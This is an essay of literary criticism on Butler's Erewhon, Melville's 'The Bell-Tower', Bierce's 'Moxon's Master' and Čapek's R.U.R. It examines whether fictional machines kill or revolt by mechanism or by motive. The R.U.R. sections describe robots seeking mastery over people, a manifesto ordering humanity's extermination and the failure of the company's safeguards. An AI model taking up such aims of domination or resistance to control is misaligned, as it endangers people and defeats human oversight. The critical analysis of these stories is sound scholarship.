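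Butler answered his own argument in *Lucubratio Ebria*, which The Press printed on 29 July 1865. He says a previous correspondent was wrong to "animalise" machines, without mentioning that he was that correspondent. He now argues that a machine is a limb that a person can put on and take off. The first was a stick that some clever monkey learned to carry. An umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. On this view, machines such as ploughs and printing presses have helped make people what they are, so it makes little sense to ask whether machines will defeat people.

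In *Erewhon* a second writer answers the philosopher by arguing that machines are human limbs, and calls man a "machinate mammal". This is a good answer to the idea that machines are a rival species. It also suggests that the stokers serve the machines' owners. In 1865 Butler had written that a rich man can attach an army of limbs to himself, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, were therefore the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. If machines are limbs, the most likely conflict is between people who own many and people who own few.

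But a limb moves when its owner wills it, and the letter of 1863 was about machines that regulate themselves. The more a machine does without instruction, the less it resembles a limb. Calling a machine a limb also does not make people less dependent on it.

Even the writer who defends machines in reply to the philosopher fears that they will make people's powers so equal that the weak survive as easily as the strong, and that the human body may become "purely rudimentary", like the knob on the pipe. Taylor and Dorin present this as Butler's own concern, but in the novel it belongs to this writer. The fear is about what people will become, and this change, too, could happen without any machine intending it.

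### The Erewhonian remedy

The Erewhonians side with the philosopher. He asks them to stop all mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years. He admits that this will cause much suffering but prefers it to a slow loss of rank.

His argument gives no reason to choose three hundred years. He has asked who can draw any line between machines and living things, and claimed that an eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup. A plough must then be a machine too, and people have depended on ploughs for far longer than on steam. The ban on further improvement makes more sense, because it ends the selection that drives the takeover, whatever the cutoff date. The Erewhonians' destruction of their machines also undermines the argument at the end of the 1863 letter, because it shows they cannot have been as helpless as Cellarius said people already were.

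### A treatise inside a novel

An embedded treatise is an essay that an author places inside a story as a document for the characters to read. Several layers separate Butler from the one in *Erewhon*. He published the book anonymously, and its invented narrator is translating an ancient writer from a foreign language. Just before the treatise begins, the narrator warns that the technical terms have doubtless led him into many errors, and that he has sometimes substituted English names and ideas where he could not translate. He later omits some passages as "hopelessly obscure", so readers can attribute a missing step in the argument to the translator.

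The device also makes the argument more persuasive than it would be in an essay, without adding any evidence that machines will take over. Readers see the horror at the watch first and learn the reasons much later, so the treatise explains something that has already puzzled them. They also know that a whole nation found the treatise convincing enough to act on.

Readers of a signed essay might have asked whether Butler believed its argument. In the novel he could make the strongest case he could and then print the reply to it, without choosing between them. He had written in two voices before. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of these ideas, he published an anonymous dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of Darwin's theory in The Press in late 1862.

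In the letter of 1863, Cellarius promises a comfortable life under the machines and then declares war on them. The novel removes this inconsistency by giving the two positions to different people. The philosopher attributes the comfortable prospect, in nearly the same words, to people who would accept it, and says that he has "nothing in common" with them. He doesn't dispute their forecast, but he cannot bear the thought of anything surpassing his race.

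### Was Butler joking?

Some reviewers took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look ridiculous. In his preface to the second edition of 1872, Butler replied that "nothing could be further from my intention" and offered the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He said that they fitted a particular book. He declined to name it in the preface, but he had already told Darwin in a letter of 11 May that it was the *Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler argued from likenesses between nature and the Bible's account of divine government that God had created both.

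In the same letter Butler calls the machine theory "obviously absurd". He says he first developed it "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. He hid his target because the book already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, and because explaining it would have made the chapters less plausible and less amusing.

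This is good evidence that Butler did not mean to mock Darwin, but weaker evidence that he meant nothing by the machines. He was apologising to a man he admired and, according to a note by the Darwin Correspondence Project, visited eight days later. Admitting that he half believed the theory would have made the apology less graceful. In his 1901 preface, Butler no longer apologises. He recalls that the extra-limbs article, which presents one side of the debate in the novel, led him to the theory of *Life and Habit* (1877), his book on heredity as a kind of memory, and he calls that theory "quite sound".

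In *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, Allen (2023) describes Butler as "a satirist captured by a serious thought". Butler reported that his friends complained they could never tell whether he was joking. By 1880 he was urging readers to see every atom as living and able, in a humble way, to feel and remember. That belief makes it hard to rule out some consciousness in a steam engine, and that possibility was the first step in the theory he had called absurd in 1872.

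Many later readers have taken Butler's machines seriously. Taylor and Dorin write of what Butler "feared", the website Critical Posthumanism treats the chapters as a challenge to human mastery over technology, and the mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler on the prospect of machines taking control. According to Ford's (2015) review of an article by Anna Neill, Neill suggests that Butler saw fiction as a way to help the mind adapt to outlandish ideas, a reading that leaves room for both humor and serious thought.

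The treatise mixes jokes with serious argument. The philosopher says that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of his ancestors had been another kind of being. Coming a year after Darwin's *Descent of Man* (1871), this is plainly a joke at the philosopher's expense, and it is also his chief reason for preferring present suffering to comfort under the machines. He is comic too when he ascribes "low cunning" to potatoes. But his warning about steam is serious. A population that has grown by using engines cannot suddenly give them up without going hungry, whether or not the engines ever have desires.

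## Melville and Bierce: automata that kill their makers

The machines in Butler's *Erewhon* take over gradually, and nobody has to die. In two American stories, a single automaton kills its maker in a few seconds, and it is hard to say why. Herman Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (1855), published before *Erewhon*, is about a mechanical bell-ringer in Renaissance Italy. Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), published after it, is about an automaton that plays chess in an inventor's back room. Neither automaton speaks or survives to be examined.

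### The stroke of one

*The Bell-Tower* (Standard Ebooks) begins with a killing by the automaton's maker, Bannadonna. He is casting the great bell for his three-hundred-foot tower when his workmen shrink from the molten metal. He strikes one of them dead with a ladle, and a splinter from the blow falls into the metal and leaves a flaw, which he conceals. A judge lets him off.

Months later Bannadonna has a heavy object hoisted to the belfry under a cloak. When two magistrates come up, he promises that the clock will strike for the first time at one the next day. Figures of twelve dancing girls, one for each hour, circle the clock-bell hand in hand, and he puts his finger on the clasped hands of Una and Dua, where the stroke will fall. At one o'clock the crowd below hears a dull thud instead of a chime. The magistrates find Bannadonna dead under the bell, his head in line with the clasped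 hands. The figure from under the cloak stands over him with its arms raised, as if to hit him again.

The narrator passes on an explanation from the more scientific townspeople:

1. The figure waits in a sentry-box. Every hour it slides along a groove to the bell, strikes it, circles round and goes back, while the bell turns to present the next pair of hands.
2. Bannadonna winds the figure so that it will skip the hours before one o'clock and then come out without fail. He also oils the groove.
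3. He goes to the bell to finish the carving. One of the magistrates has called Una's smile a fatal one, and he may be trying to soften it. He forgets the time, with his back to the sentry-box.
4. At one the figure comes out, silently because of the oil. It aims at Una's hand and hits the head in between.
5. Its arms spring back up, and the body blocks its return.

None of these steps requires a motive. The account also fits the chisel beside the dead man's hand, the oil flask spilled across the track, and the time and place he himself had announced. Even the figure's raised arms, the most threatening thing in the scene, are just the position it travels in.

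Among the older explanations, the one in Melville's "The Bell-Tower" comes closest to a machine carrying its given aim too far, although the figure strikes only once, at the right time and in the right place. Bannadonna gave it a good order, unlike Goethe's apprentice, and died because he was standing where it struck.

### What nobody saw

Melville's narrator does not vouch for this explanation. He says it may have "absent or defective links" and gives it for want of a better one. Nobody saw the blow, and several earlier details suggest that the cloaked object is alive. A blacksmith watching it go up thinks it is a living man. The magistrates think it has changed position under the cloak, and on the stairs they hear what may be a footstep overhead. Bannadonna blames falling mortar, but one magistrate points out that none fell while they were up there. Wind and nerves could account for most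 of this. But according to the clockwork explanation, Bannadonna unpacked the figure only after the magistrates had left, so the footstep remains unexplained.

The magistrates then send for a gun, and some people report a shot followed by a whizzing sound like the snapping of a mainspring. The whizzing would be good evidence of clockwork if the figure was the target, but others say the shot was for a terrified spaniel. The same night the two magistrates sink the figure, which is the best evidence, far out at sea, and they never reveal all they know.

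Melville's biblical comparisons make the death look intended. The narrator likens the figure to Jael, who deliberately kills a sleeping general in the Book of Judges by driving a tent peg through his head. Bannadonna jokingly calls the figure Haman, after the courtier in the Book of Esther who dies on the gallows he had built for someone else, though that fate is closer to Bannadonna's own. The comparisons suggest that Bannadonna deserved his death, but they are not evidence that the figure wanted to kill him.

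### The iron slave

The story repeatedly describes the figure as a slave. People believed that Bannadonna meant it as a first trial for a new kind of serf, an "elephantine Helot" (helots were serfs in ancient Sparta) that would be stronger than a lion and as patient as an ass. He would have named this serf Talus, "iron slave to Bannadonna, and, through him, to man". The figure wears manacles, though a bell-ringer has no obvious need for them. In the closing paragraph, "the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord; but, in obedience, slew him".

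When the story came out, slavery was legal in fifteen American states. Melville reprinted it in *The Piazza Tales* (1856) alongside "Benito Cereno", in which an American captain spends most of a day on a Spanish slave ship without realising that the slaves have seized it.

"The Bell-Tower" supports an antislavery reading well in its portrait of Bannadonna as a master. He kills a workman and goes free because the state admires his bell, and he dies while the servant he has chained does its job. The automaton is harder to fit into this reading because it kills by obeying, without the reasons that enslaved people had to rebel. A strict allegorical reading would imply that slavery destroys masters by accident, which leaves out the grievance of the enslaved.

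One way round this is to distrust the clockwork theory, though the position of Bannadonna's body still favours an accident. The theory circulates in a town that gave him a state funeral after two officials had secretly disposed of the figure, and a slaveholding society would also rather hear about an accident than a revolt. On this reading, the townspeople make much the same mistake as the captain in "Benito Cereno", who takes the slaves' obedience at face value. But Bannadonna died at one o'clock with his head in front of Una's hand, and a rebel could have struck at any hour of the night and anywhere in the belfry.

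### Moxon's argument that machines think

Bierce's story, which Standard Ebooks' *Moxon's Master* gives in full, opens with the question of whether a machine can think. Moxon, an inventor, tells the narrator that a machine thinks "about the work that it is doing". He first cites a dictionary that defines a machine as any instrument or organization that applies power to produce an effect, then argues that a man fits this definition and thinks. This shows at most that one kind of machine thinks, and the narrator had already said that by "machine" he meant something people make.

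Moxon's evidence from plants is better. He once planted a climbing vine a yard from a stake and moved the stake whenever the vine had nearly reached it. The vine changed course each time, but after several moves it stopped following the stake and climbed a tree instead. He also cites a eucalyptus root that grew along a drain until a stone wall interrupted the drain. The root followed the wall to a hole, grew through it and reached the rest of the drain on the other side. Moxon says this proves that plants think. Butler's philosopher had made a similar claim about potatoes, but Moxon is not joking. His cases show that a plant can keep adjusting its growth to reach something, but the dispute is over whether that takes thought.

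Moxon then uses crystals to make his case. He says people credit soldiers who form a square with reason and geese that fly in a V with instinct, but have no word for what makes atoms arrange themselves into a perfect solid. He asks how anyone can explain this without intelligent cooperation among the atoms. The narrator can't explain it, but that is no reason to accept Moxon's explanation.

Moxon then borrows a definition of life from the philosopher Herbert Spencer, which Library of America's *From Ambrose Bierce* (2018) traces to *The Principles of Biology* (1864–67). Life, roughly, is a definite combination of different changes, some simultaneous and some successive, that correspond to external things and events. Moxon says a running machine meets every part of this definition, and he is nearly right, since a steam engine with a governor adjusts its own valve when the load changes. But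 a definition that covers a steam engine may be too broad, and this one doesn't address thought.

The narrator objects that Spencer describes life without giving its cause. Moxon replies, citing John Stuart Mill, that we know a cause only as something that regularly comes before its effect. He jokes that someone who had only ever seen rabbits with dogs chasing them would think the rabbit caused the dog.

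All this rests on Moxon's belief that every atom is conscious, which is close to what Butler argued in 1880. Moxon adds that matter absorbs some of its maker's intelligence and purpose as he shapes it, and that complex machines absorb more. If so, his chess-player would have got its purpose from him, and though it might badly want to win, it would have no agenda of its own.

### The game and the killing

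The conversation breaks off once, when Moxon hears a noise from the workshop and runs to investigate. The narrator later leaves annoyed, but as he walks through the rain he keeps recalling Moxon's remark that "Consciousness is the creature of Rhythm." The remark persuades him, and he returns to the house and opens the workshop door.

| Moment | What the narrator sees or hears | What he infers |
|---|---|---|
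| The interruption | Thumps like a hand on a table, a scuffle, hard breathing and a whispered "Damn you!"; Moxon returns with four parallel scratches on his cheek | Someone is in the workshop, probably a woman |
| The game | A squat figure in a fez, seen from behind, moves the chess pieces slowly and evenly | It is a man, then a mute man, then a machine |
| Near the end | The figure shrugs and hits the table with its fist | It seems irritated |
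| After Moxon calls checkmate | Wheels whir inside the figure, and it begins to shake | Some controlling part has slipped |
| The attack | The figure lunges and seizes Moxon's throat; the candle goes out, and a white flash lights up its calm, painted face | The automaton has murdered its inventor |

The narrator wakes in hospital three days later, with Moxon's workman, Haley, looking after him. Haley says he carried the narrator out of Moxon's house as it burned, perhaps after a lightning strike. Moxon's funeral was yesterday. When the narrator says the automaton killed Moxon, Haley is silent for a long time, then asks, "Do you know that?" The narrator answers that he saw it. Many years later, he says he would now be less confident.

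### An angry machine, a broken one or a man in a box

The story invites readers to think that the machine attacks because it lost. The machine shows temper during the game, and Moxon blamed the earlier scuffle on a machine that "lost its temper". But the narrator sees a checkmate followed by an attack and assumes the first caused the second, which is the mistake Moxon describes in his rabbit example. The expression of deep thought he notices on the killer's face isn't evidence of thought either, because the face is painted.

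A breakdown explains more of the attack than it first seems to. Moxon says the earlier scuffle happened because he had left a machine "in action with nothing to act upon". Checkmate puts it in that position again, because the game is over and it has no move to make. Engines that lose their load can race out of control, and the narrator hears the whirring grow louder before the attack. The thump on the table need not show anger at losing, since the narrator had heard a similar thump when nobody was playing. But a breakdown does not explain the machine's aim well, because its hands still reach Moxon's throat when he throws himself backward.

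Or the story may contain no thinking machine at all. The fez and the box-like seat recall the Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that toured Europe and America from 1770 with a human player inside. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond in 1835 and concluded that it was a fraud, partly because he thought a pure machine would always win. He was right about the fraud, but a machine can play chess badly, so Moxon's victory doesn't prove that his opponent was human.

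Scholars have proposed several people as the person hidden inside Moxon's automaton. Rottensteiner's *Notes and Correspondence* (1988) describes a 1985 essay in which E. F. Bleiler suggested that Moxon's mistress hid there and strangled him with its mechanical hands, and that the narrator was drunk. Rottensteiner points out that the story never mentions alcohol. He proposes Haley instead, whom he takes to be Moxon's lover, jealous of the young visitor. This explains Haley's convenient arrival at the fire and his interest in what the narrator remembers. The text never mentions a love affair, but Rottensteiner allows that an ordinary quarrel between master and pupil would also be enough of a motive.

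He also finds a clue in the title, taking Moxon's "master" to be Haley, the master craftsman. That clue is weaker if Author Wars' *A Night at Moxon's* is right that the story itself was called "A Night at Moxon's" in 1899 and became "Moxon's Master" only in 1910.

Canty, in *Notes and Correspondence* (1996), also puts Haley in the machine but thinks the murder was a performance. He argues that Moxon wants to convert the narrator, leaves the doors unlocked for him and is acting out his own death when real lightning kills him. Moxon's careless play fits this reading, since the narrator knows little about chess. But Moxon could hardly have counted on the narrator to come back through a storm. Canty also gives Haley a "haggard look" at the bedside, but in Bierce's story Haley is smiling.

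Library of America says the theories about a hidden human have not gained much traction. It quotes a parody by the science fiction writer Damon Knight, who named the dentist of Moxon's brother as the culprit because Bierce suspiciously never mentions either of them. The parody is fair to the love affairs in these theories, but less fair to the suspicion of a hidden man, which the narrator shares for much of the story and Haley's question revives at the end.

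All of these theories depend on one uncertain witness. The narrator is soaked, elated and newly converted to Moxon's philosophy. He changes his mind repeatedly about what is in the room, then spends three days unconscious. His uncertainty makes the story more believable, because someone who admits doubt sounds honest, and readers who weigh the clues for themselves may forget that every clue comes from him. Melville achieves a similar effect with a narrator who reports a whole town's rumours and calls them rumours.

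### Evidence that would decide

In both stories, the maker's death could look the same whether or not the machine had a motive. The difference lies in what the machine would have done under other circumstances. Melville's magistrates could have tested this by winding the figure up again and hanging a sack of grain a few feet to one side of the clasp. If the figure ran along its groove and hit the bell, Bannadonna died because of where he was standing. If it left the groove to hit the sack, or came out at the wrong hour, that would be evidence against the clockwork explanation. The text already supports the first result, so mechanism is the better explanation of his death.

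The evidence in Bierce's story is too thin for a verdict. Looking inside the automaton would have settled whether it held a person, but the fire presumably destroyed it. If it was a machine, someone would have had to run it again, first idling with an empty chair opposite and then in games that it won and lost. Attacks on an empty chair would point to a breakdown, while attacks only on players who had beaten it would suggest something like resentment. (Čapek's Dr. Gall at least gets to examine a robot after its outburst.)

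Moxon had already run this kind of experiment in his garden, when he moved the stake to see whether the vine would follow. The vine did follow, whereas Melville's figure is not known to have followed anything. But a vine can follow a stake without hating it or thinking about it. Similarly, if the automaton had chased Moxon round the room, an accident would have been very unlikely, but the chase would not have shown that the machine was angry.

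## R.U.R. (1920): why the robots revolt

Čapek's robots are easier to study than Melville's and Bierce's automata. They talk, a scientist tests one of them after an outburst, and the factory's managers spend much of an act arguing about what went wrong.

The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company with a factory on a remote island. Its general manager, Harry Domin, explains the business to Helena Glory, a 21-year-old visitor who wants to liberate the robots on behalf of a charity called the Humanity League. By the second act, set ten years later, they are married.

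### A worker with nothing unnecessary

In Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's 1923 English version, Domin says that a physiologist named Rossum discovered a substance in 1932 that behaved like living matter but had a different chemistry. Old Rossum wanted to prove that God was no longer necessary, so he set out to copy a human being in full. It took him ten years to make a man, who lived for three days. Then young Rossum, an engineer (and the old man's nephew in David Wyllie's fuller translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921)), arrived and thought it absurd to spend so long on one man. He shut the old man up in a laboratory and worked out how much of a human being a worker needs.

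Young Rossum decided that a worker needs very little of what makes us human. A man feels happy, plays the piano and likes going for a walk, and none of this helps him to weave or count. Domin says the best worker is the cheapest, meaning the one with the fewest needs. So young Rossum left out pleasure, nearly all bodily pain and the ability to reproduce. The company still makes female robots, because customers are used to female typists and servants, but the sexes are indifferent to each other. The robots are strong and intelligent, and they have remarkable memories. In Wyllie's translation, a robot could repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word but never thinks of anything new.

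The factory mixes the paste for a thousand robots at a time, prepares brains and livers in vats and spins nerves in a mill. In Wyllie's translation, Domin adds that new robots go through an apprenticeship, during which they "need to get used to the idea that they exist", and that fifteen thousand robots leave the factory each day. The price of a robot has fallen from ten thousand dollars to a hundred and fifty in fifteen years. One robot replaces two and a half workmen, and the best last about twenty years.

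Helena refuses to believe that Domin's typist, Sulla, is a robot, so he offers to have her cut open. Sulla would allow it. When asked what would happen to her, she replies, "I should cease to move." Marius, the robot who would take her to the dissecting room, says he is not afraid of death and cannot tell whether he would be sorry for her. If these answers are accurate, neither robot minds whether it lives or dies, so they probably have no goals of their own and nothing to gain by rebelling.

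### Pain, and the robots that gnash their teeth

Dr. Gall, the head of physiology, is already making pain nerves for the robots. Because they feel no pain, they put their hands into machines and smash their heads, which is expensive. When Helena asks whether feeling pain will make them happier, he says, "On the contrary," but adds that they will be technically more perfect.

Gall wants the robots to feel pain only to protect the company's property. But a robot that pulls its hand out of a machine because it feels pain has something it wants to avoid, whether or not its owner cares about the hand. Avoiding pain is the first interest of its own that anyone gives a robot, though it is a long way from rebellion.

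Some robots already behave as if they had a soul. They suddenly throw down whatever they are holding, stand still and gnash their teeth, which the staff call robot's cramp. The company then sends them to the stamping mill to be ground up. Hallemeier, who runs the robots' psychological training, calls the cramp a breakdown in the mechanism and compares it to epilepsy. Helena says it is the soul, and perhaps a sort of revolt.

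Froese, in *What is 'the Secret of Life'?*, thinks Helena is on the right track. He argues that a machine can fail but doesn't get angry about failing, so a robot that grinds its teeth may be expressing frustration. This assumes that the grinding is a sign of anger, which is the point in dispute. People clench their jaws in epileptic seizures without being angry. A better reason to keep the question open is that the company destroys every robot that has an attack, so no one can find out whether it was angry.

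Robot's cramp also bears on the later argument about who is to blame for the revolt. Gall confesses to altering the robots, but he began only three years before the revolt, and Hallemeier describes the cramp ten years before the revolt. If the cramp was resistance, the robots were resisting before Gall altered them.

### From cheap labour to extinction

Domin predicted that robots would end poverty within ten years by making everything practically free. He calls the violence of those years "passing troubles": workers in America rose up and smashed robots, people armed the robots against the rebels, and governments then used them as soldiers in many wars.

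On the tenth anniversary of her arrival, Helena reads week-old newspapers with her servant, Nana. They learn that robot soldiers have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens in an occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. Robots at Le Havre have founded an organization and appealed to robots throughout the world, and another week has passed without a recorded human birth.

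Gall can't explain why births have stopped, though he says it is almost as if nature were offended. In Wyllie's translation, the company's builder, Alquist, blames a paradise where nobody has to work or suffer, which leaves no need for people. This doesn't work as biology, since comfort might make families smaller but would hardly bring births to zero everywhere. The sterility still matters to the plot, because it means humanity is dying out before any robot rebels. Universities have petitioned for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and Gall says the public would stone anyone who tried to stop production.

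Helena decides to stop robot production herself. She takes old Rossum's manuscript, the only record of how to make robots, from her husband's strongbox and burns both copies. Nobody has told her that the managers are counting on the manuscript to save their lives.

Helena had earlier begged Gall to give the robots souls. He said he could change only their bodies, but he secretly altered a few hundred of them, partly because he was in love with her. She hoped that robots more like people would understand people better and be unable to hate them. "Nobody can hate man more than man," Domin replies when he finds out.

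### What Radius wants

Radius is one of the altered robots. Gall gave him a better brain than a human's, and Helena put him in charge of the library so he could read everything and show the world that robots were equal to people. On the morning of the anniversary, he smashes statues, gnashes his teeth and foams at the mouth. Helena has him brought to her and asks what is wrong.

Radius tells Helena to send him to the stamping mill, because he will not work for her. He says people are neither as strong nor as skilful as robots, and all they do is talk and give orders. He doesn't want a master. Helena suggests he could be in charge of many robots, but he refuses, saying, "I want to be master over people."

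Unlike Frankenstein's creature, Radius does not complain of an injury. In Wyllie's translation, Helena asks whether anyone has harmed him, and he answers only, "You say words." He argues that robots can do everything, while people can do nothing but talk. If so, it makes little sense for people to command robots, which supports his refusal to have a master but not his wish to become one. A robot who can do everything himself doesn't need human servants, especially incapable ones. He could have had power by accepting Helena's offer, so he apparently wants power over the people who now have it over him.

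Radius clearly has an agenda of his own. Nobody gave him the aim of ruling people, and a better order wouldn't remove it. He also doesn't sound like a faulty machine, since his fit is over, he answers what Helena asks, and his answers are consistent.

Only Radius's indifference to death is doubtful. He asks three times in a few minutes to be sent to the stamping mill, much as Sulla agreed to let Marius take her to the dissecting room. But when Helena sits down to write a note asking Domin to spare him, he turns his head uneasily and asks twice what she is going to do.

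### The needle and the threat

Gall comes in and examines Radius. He sticks a needle into the robot's hand, and Radius starts violently. Then Gall listens to Radius's heart and tells him that he is going to the stamping mill to be ground to powder, and that the pain will make him scream aloud. Radius trembles. Gall says he was mistaken and that Helena has put in a good word for Radius. Radius relaxes, and Gall, still listening, remarks that the news makes a difference.

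Gall isn't sure whether Radius's attack was stubbornness, anger or revolt, but he concludes that it was not an ordinary robot's attack. Radius was sweating with fear and his heart fluttered like a human one, so Gall doubts that "the rascal" is still a robot.

The threat makes this a good experiment. The needle shows only that Radius has working pain nerves, which Gall had been planning to give all robots for industrial reasons. In the second step, nothing touches Radius. Only his belief about what will happen to him changes, and his heart responds, first to the threat and then to the pardon. A damaged mechanism might shake at any time, but it would not calm down on hearing about a pardon. Sulla and Marius, by contrast, both spoke of the same fate without any sign of alarm.

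The test still proves less than Gall needs. He threatened pain as well as death, so Radius may have feared only the pain, as a clever robot with pain nerves and a good memory would even without a secret alteration. Nor does fear show a wish to rebel, since a frightened horse would react the same way without wanting to rule anybody. The experiment shows that Radius cares what happens to him, but the evidence that he refuses on purpose comes from his conversation with Helena.

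The examination is weaker in Wyllie's translation, where Gall checks Radius's pupils and uses the needle but never threatens him. Gall therefore learns about the robot's nerves but little about its mind. Even so, he rules out robot's cramp and suggests rage or defiance. In both versions he lets Radius go, and Radius judges the procedure by factory standards, saying "You do unnecessary things" as he leaves in the 1923 text.

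### The boat that came on time

The managers have had no mail or telegrams for a week. They know about Le Havre and fear that the revolt has spread, until the mail boat appears exactly on schedule. Hallemeier is overjoyed. He says that if the timetable holds good, so do human laws and the laws of the universe.

But the boat is carrying only leaflets from the robots. The managers took its arrival on time as proof of what they hoped, that humans were still in control. Robots are very punctual, as the engineer, Fabry, points out, so a boat under their control would arrive on time too.

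The leaflet proclaims man an enemy and an outlaw in the universe. It calls people parasites on the robots, who are stronger and more intelligent. It orders all robots to kill every man and woman but save the factories, railways, mines and raw materials. They must then go back to work, because "Work must not be stopped."

This manifesto calls for killing people, which the robots' makers never wanted, but the robots still mean to work ceaselessly, as their makers did want, even with nobody left to work for. Young Rossum rejected everything in a human being that didn't contribute to work, and the robots apply a similar standard when they decide whom to kill. When they take the house, they spare only Alquist, who still lays bricks, because "He works with his hands like the Robots."

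### Explanations from a besieged room

By the third act, silent robots with identical faces surround Helena's drawing room. Fabry has electrified the garden railing, and Busman, the company's business manager, is doing the accounts. The others argue about who is to blame for the revolt.

Gall first blames Europe for teaching the robots to fight. This explains why the revolt is going well, since the robots who have captured the company's gunboat and turned its guns on the house are practised marksmen. But it doesn't explain why they revolted, because the robot soldiers in the newspaper killed on a human commander's orders. Stepney makes the same objection in *R.U.R. and the test of time*, arguing that robots who had learned to fight could still be "emotionless drones just obeying orders".

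Alquist says that making robots at all was the crime, and that everyone in the room has destroyed mankind for profit and progress. Domin furiously replies that he never worked an hour for the shareholders. He says he hated poverty and wanted to make all of humanity "an aristocracy nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". Greed explains why the shareholders ignored the universities, but Domin's exchange with Alquist suggests that greed wasn't necessary, since Domin's ideals led him to run the same factory at the same speed. Neither motive explains what the robots want. Alquist is assigning blame, which doesn't explain why Radius wishes to rule.

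Gall then confesses that he changed the robots' "irritability", by which he means how readily they react. After that, he says, they stopped being machines, became aware of their superiority and began to hate people. Helena interrupts to say that he did it at her request, which explains his motive but doesn't add a second cause of the revolt. She reasoned badly in thinking that robots would not hate people if they were more like them, since human history shows that people hate each other too.

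Much of the plot supports Gall. The trouble follows his alteration, and a robot he altered leads the attack on the house. In Wyllie's translation, Gall also mentions that a firm in Le Havre bought Damon, the best robot he had made. Le Havre is where the robots first organised, but nobody in the scene makes the connection. This clue is missing from the 1923 text, and according to Seton Hill University, Selver combined two of the robot characters into one.

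However, the alteration doesn't always produce rebels. Gall also made a robot named Helena after Domin's wife. The robot is beautiful, dreamy and useless for work, and she has never threatened anybody.

### Busman's arithmetic

Gall tells Busman that he started altering robots three years ago and has altered a few hundred. Busman answers that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and that the change is "of no consequence whatsoever". He blames the revolt on the number of robots. He says the company was bound to make them stronger than humanity some day, because demand controls the output.

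His ratio gives the size of the robot population. If "a few hundred" means three hundred, the world has three hundred million robots:

300 altered robots × 1,000,000 = 300,000,000 robots

This roughly agrees with the other figures. Fifteen thousand robots a day is about five and a half million a year, or 110 million over the twenty years a good robot lasts. The factory would have to average nearly three times that rate to reach three hundred million, which is plausible for a business whose customers kept ordering more. In the epilogue, a robot reports that eight million died in the past year. With steady production and twenty-year lifespans, fifteen million would wear out each year, but a growing population is mostly young, so the lower number makes sense.

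Hallemeier is probably exaggerating when he says that the robots outnumbered "us" by at least a thousand to one. If he means all of humanity, three hundred million robots would imply at most three hundred thousand people in the world. Robot soldiers had just killed more than twice that many in one territory, and there were still governments, universities and armies. His claim would be true of the island, where over thirty people live among a hundred thousand robots, a ratio of about three thousand to one, but he is talking about the worldwide revolt.

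If the world still had about two billion people, as in Čapek's time, humans would outnumber the robots by more than six to one, and the robots' strength would come from their position. They do the work, serve in the armies and have seized the firearms, railways, ships and radio stations. Busman is right that millions of orders from customers put them in that position. In a line that Froese quotes from the fuller text, each new order "added its own pebble to the avalanche". Butler's buyers made themselves dependent on steam in much the same way.

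Froese takes this to mean that the robots' awareness became dangerous because they interacted in growing numbers. But Busman's pebbles stand for purchase orders, and he does not mention the robots affecting one another.

The robots' numbers also don't fully explain the revolt. When Helena first arrived, before the alteration, a handful of people already lived on the island among a hundred thousand robots, with another 347,000 in the warehouse, and for years nothing happened. Missionaries and anarchists were free to preach to the robots, who remembered every word but did not act on it.

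Busman's arithmetic is correct, but his conclusion would follow only if each robot contributed equally to the revolt. Stepney suggests that a few altered robots learned to hate and gave the orders, and that the unaltered millions obeyed. The wording of the manifesto supports her. It is addressed to ordinary robots as an order ("we command you"), whereas the missionaries tried to persuade them. Robots were also used to taking instructions from other robots. In the first act, Marius brings in two labourers for Domin and stops them with a touch. Helena also assumed that Radius could be put in charge of others.

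On this reading, the revolt has two of the causes found in the older tales. The leaders have their own goals, and their followers resemble the apprentice's broom, which obeyed someone other than its owner. Gall explains the leaders, and Busman explains why they could win. Nothing in the play explains why an ordinary robot would put a robot's command above its owner's, which is the weakest point in the combined account.

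### Safeguards

The company had several protections against its robots. One was a strict rule that any robot that had a fit went to the stamping mill. Helena's note saved Radius from the mill, and during the siege she stopped Fabry from shooting him. By sparing Radius, she gave the attackers their leader, but she didn't start the revolt, because the robots' organization at Le Havre was already at least a week old when she wrote the note.

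The managers rely mostly on Rossum's manuscript. They plan to escape with it on the gunboat and wait. Robots can't reproduce, so the managers expect them to give in within a month once they find that they can't manufacture more robots either. The plan makes some sense, since in the epilogue Radius offers Alquist the whole earth for the formula. But the threat works slowly, because robots can live up to twenty years, and it works only on robots who care whether more are made, which Sulla and Marius presumably would not.

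With robots surrounding the house, Busman proposes trading the manuscript for the managers' lives, warning that the robots will otherwise find it themselves. He also wants to shell the factory once they are safely at sea, but Domin considers that cheating, and they vote to sell honestly. Helena, whom nobody has consulted, then tells them that she burned the manuscript that morning. The managers had hidden both the danger and the plan from her so that she wouldn't worry. Busman instead tries to buy off the robots with half a billion in cash, but he touches the electrified railing and dies.

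Stepney wonders why losing the manuscript should matter, since the factory survives and the robots who ran it could work out the process. In the epilogue they have tried, but the machines produce only shapeless lumps to which no skin will stick. The robots may have failed because they can repeat a procedure but not rediscover one, which would fit Wyllie's remark that they lack new ideas. Stepney also concludes that one should keep backups, but a second copy of the manuscript did exist and burned in the same fire.

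While he still thought the revolt had failed, Domin announced a further plan. He would build a factory in every country to make "National Robots" of different colours and languages, and teach each make to hate all the others. "So humanity will be safe," he says. He is right that the danger lies in robots acting together. But Hallemeier had said that robots have no passions, so Domin would have to make millions of them capable of hatred, and he has no way to ensure they would hate only other robots. Many would also be soldiers, fighting in places where humans live.

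### A trial without the accused

The siege works like a trial. Fabry cross-examines Gall about whether he changed the robots and whether he foresaw the consequences. Helena contradicts a witness, and Busman produces figures. Gall's confession is persuasive because he gains nothing by it, and Helena's is persuasive because it clears him and implicates her. Spectators hear each theory from the person best placed to know about it, then hear someone else dispute it. They must decide for themselves, because the robots capture the electric works before the characters can agree.

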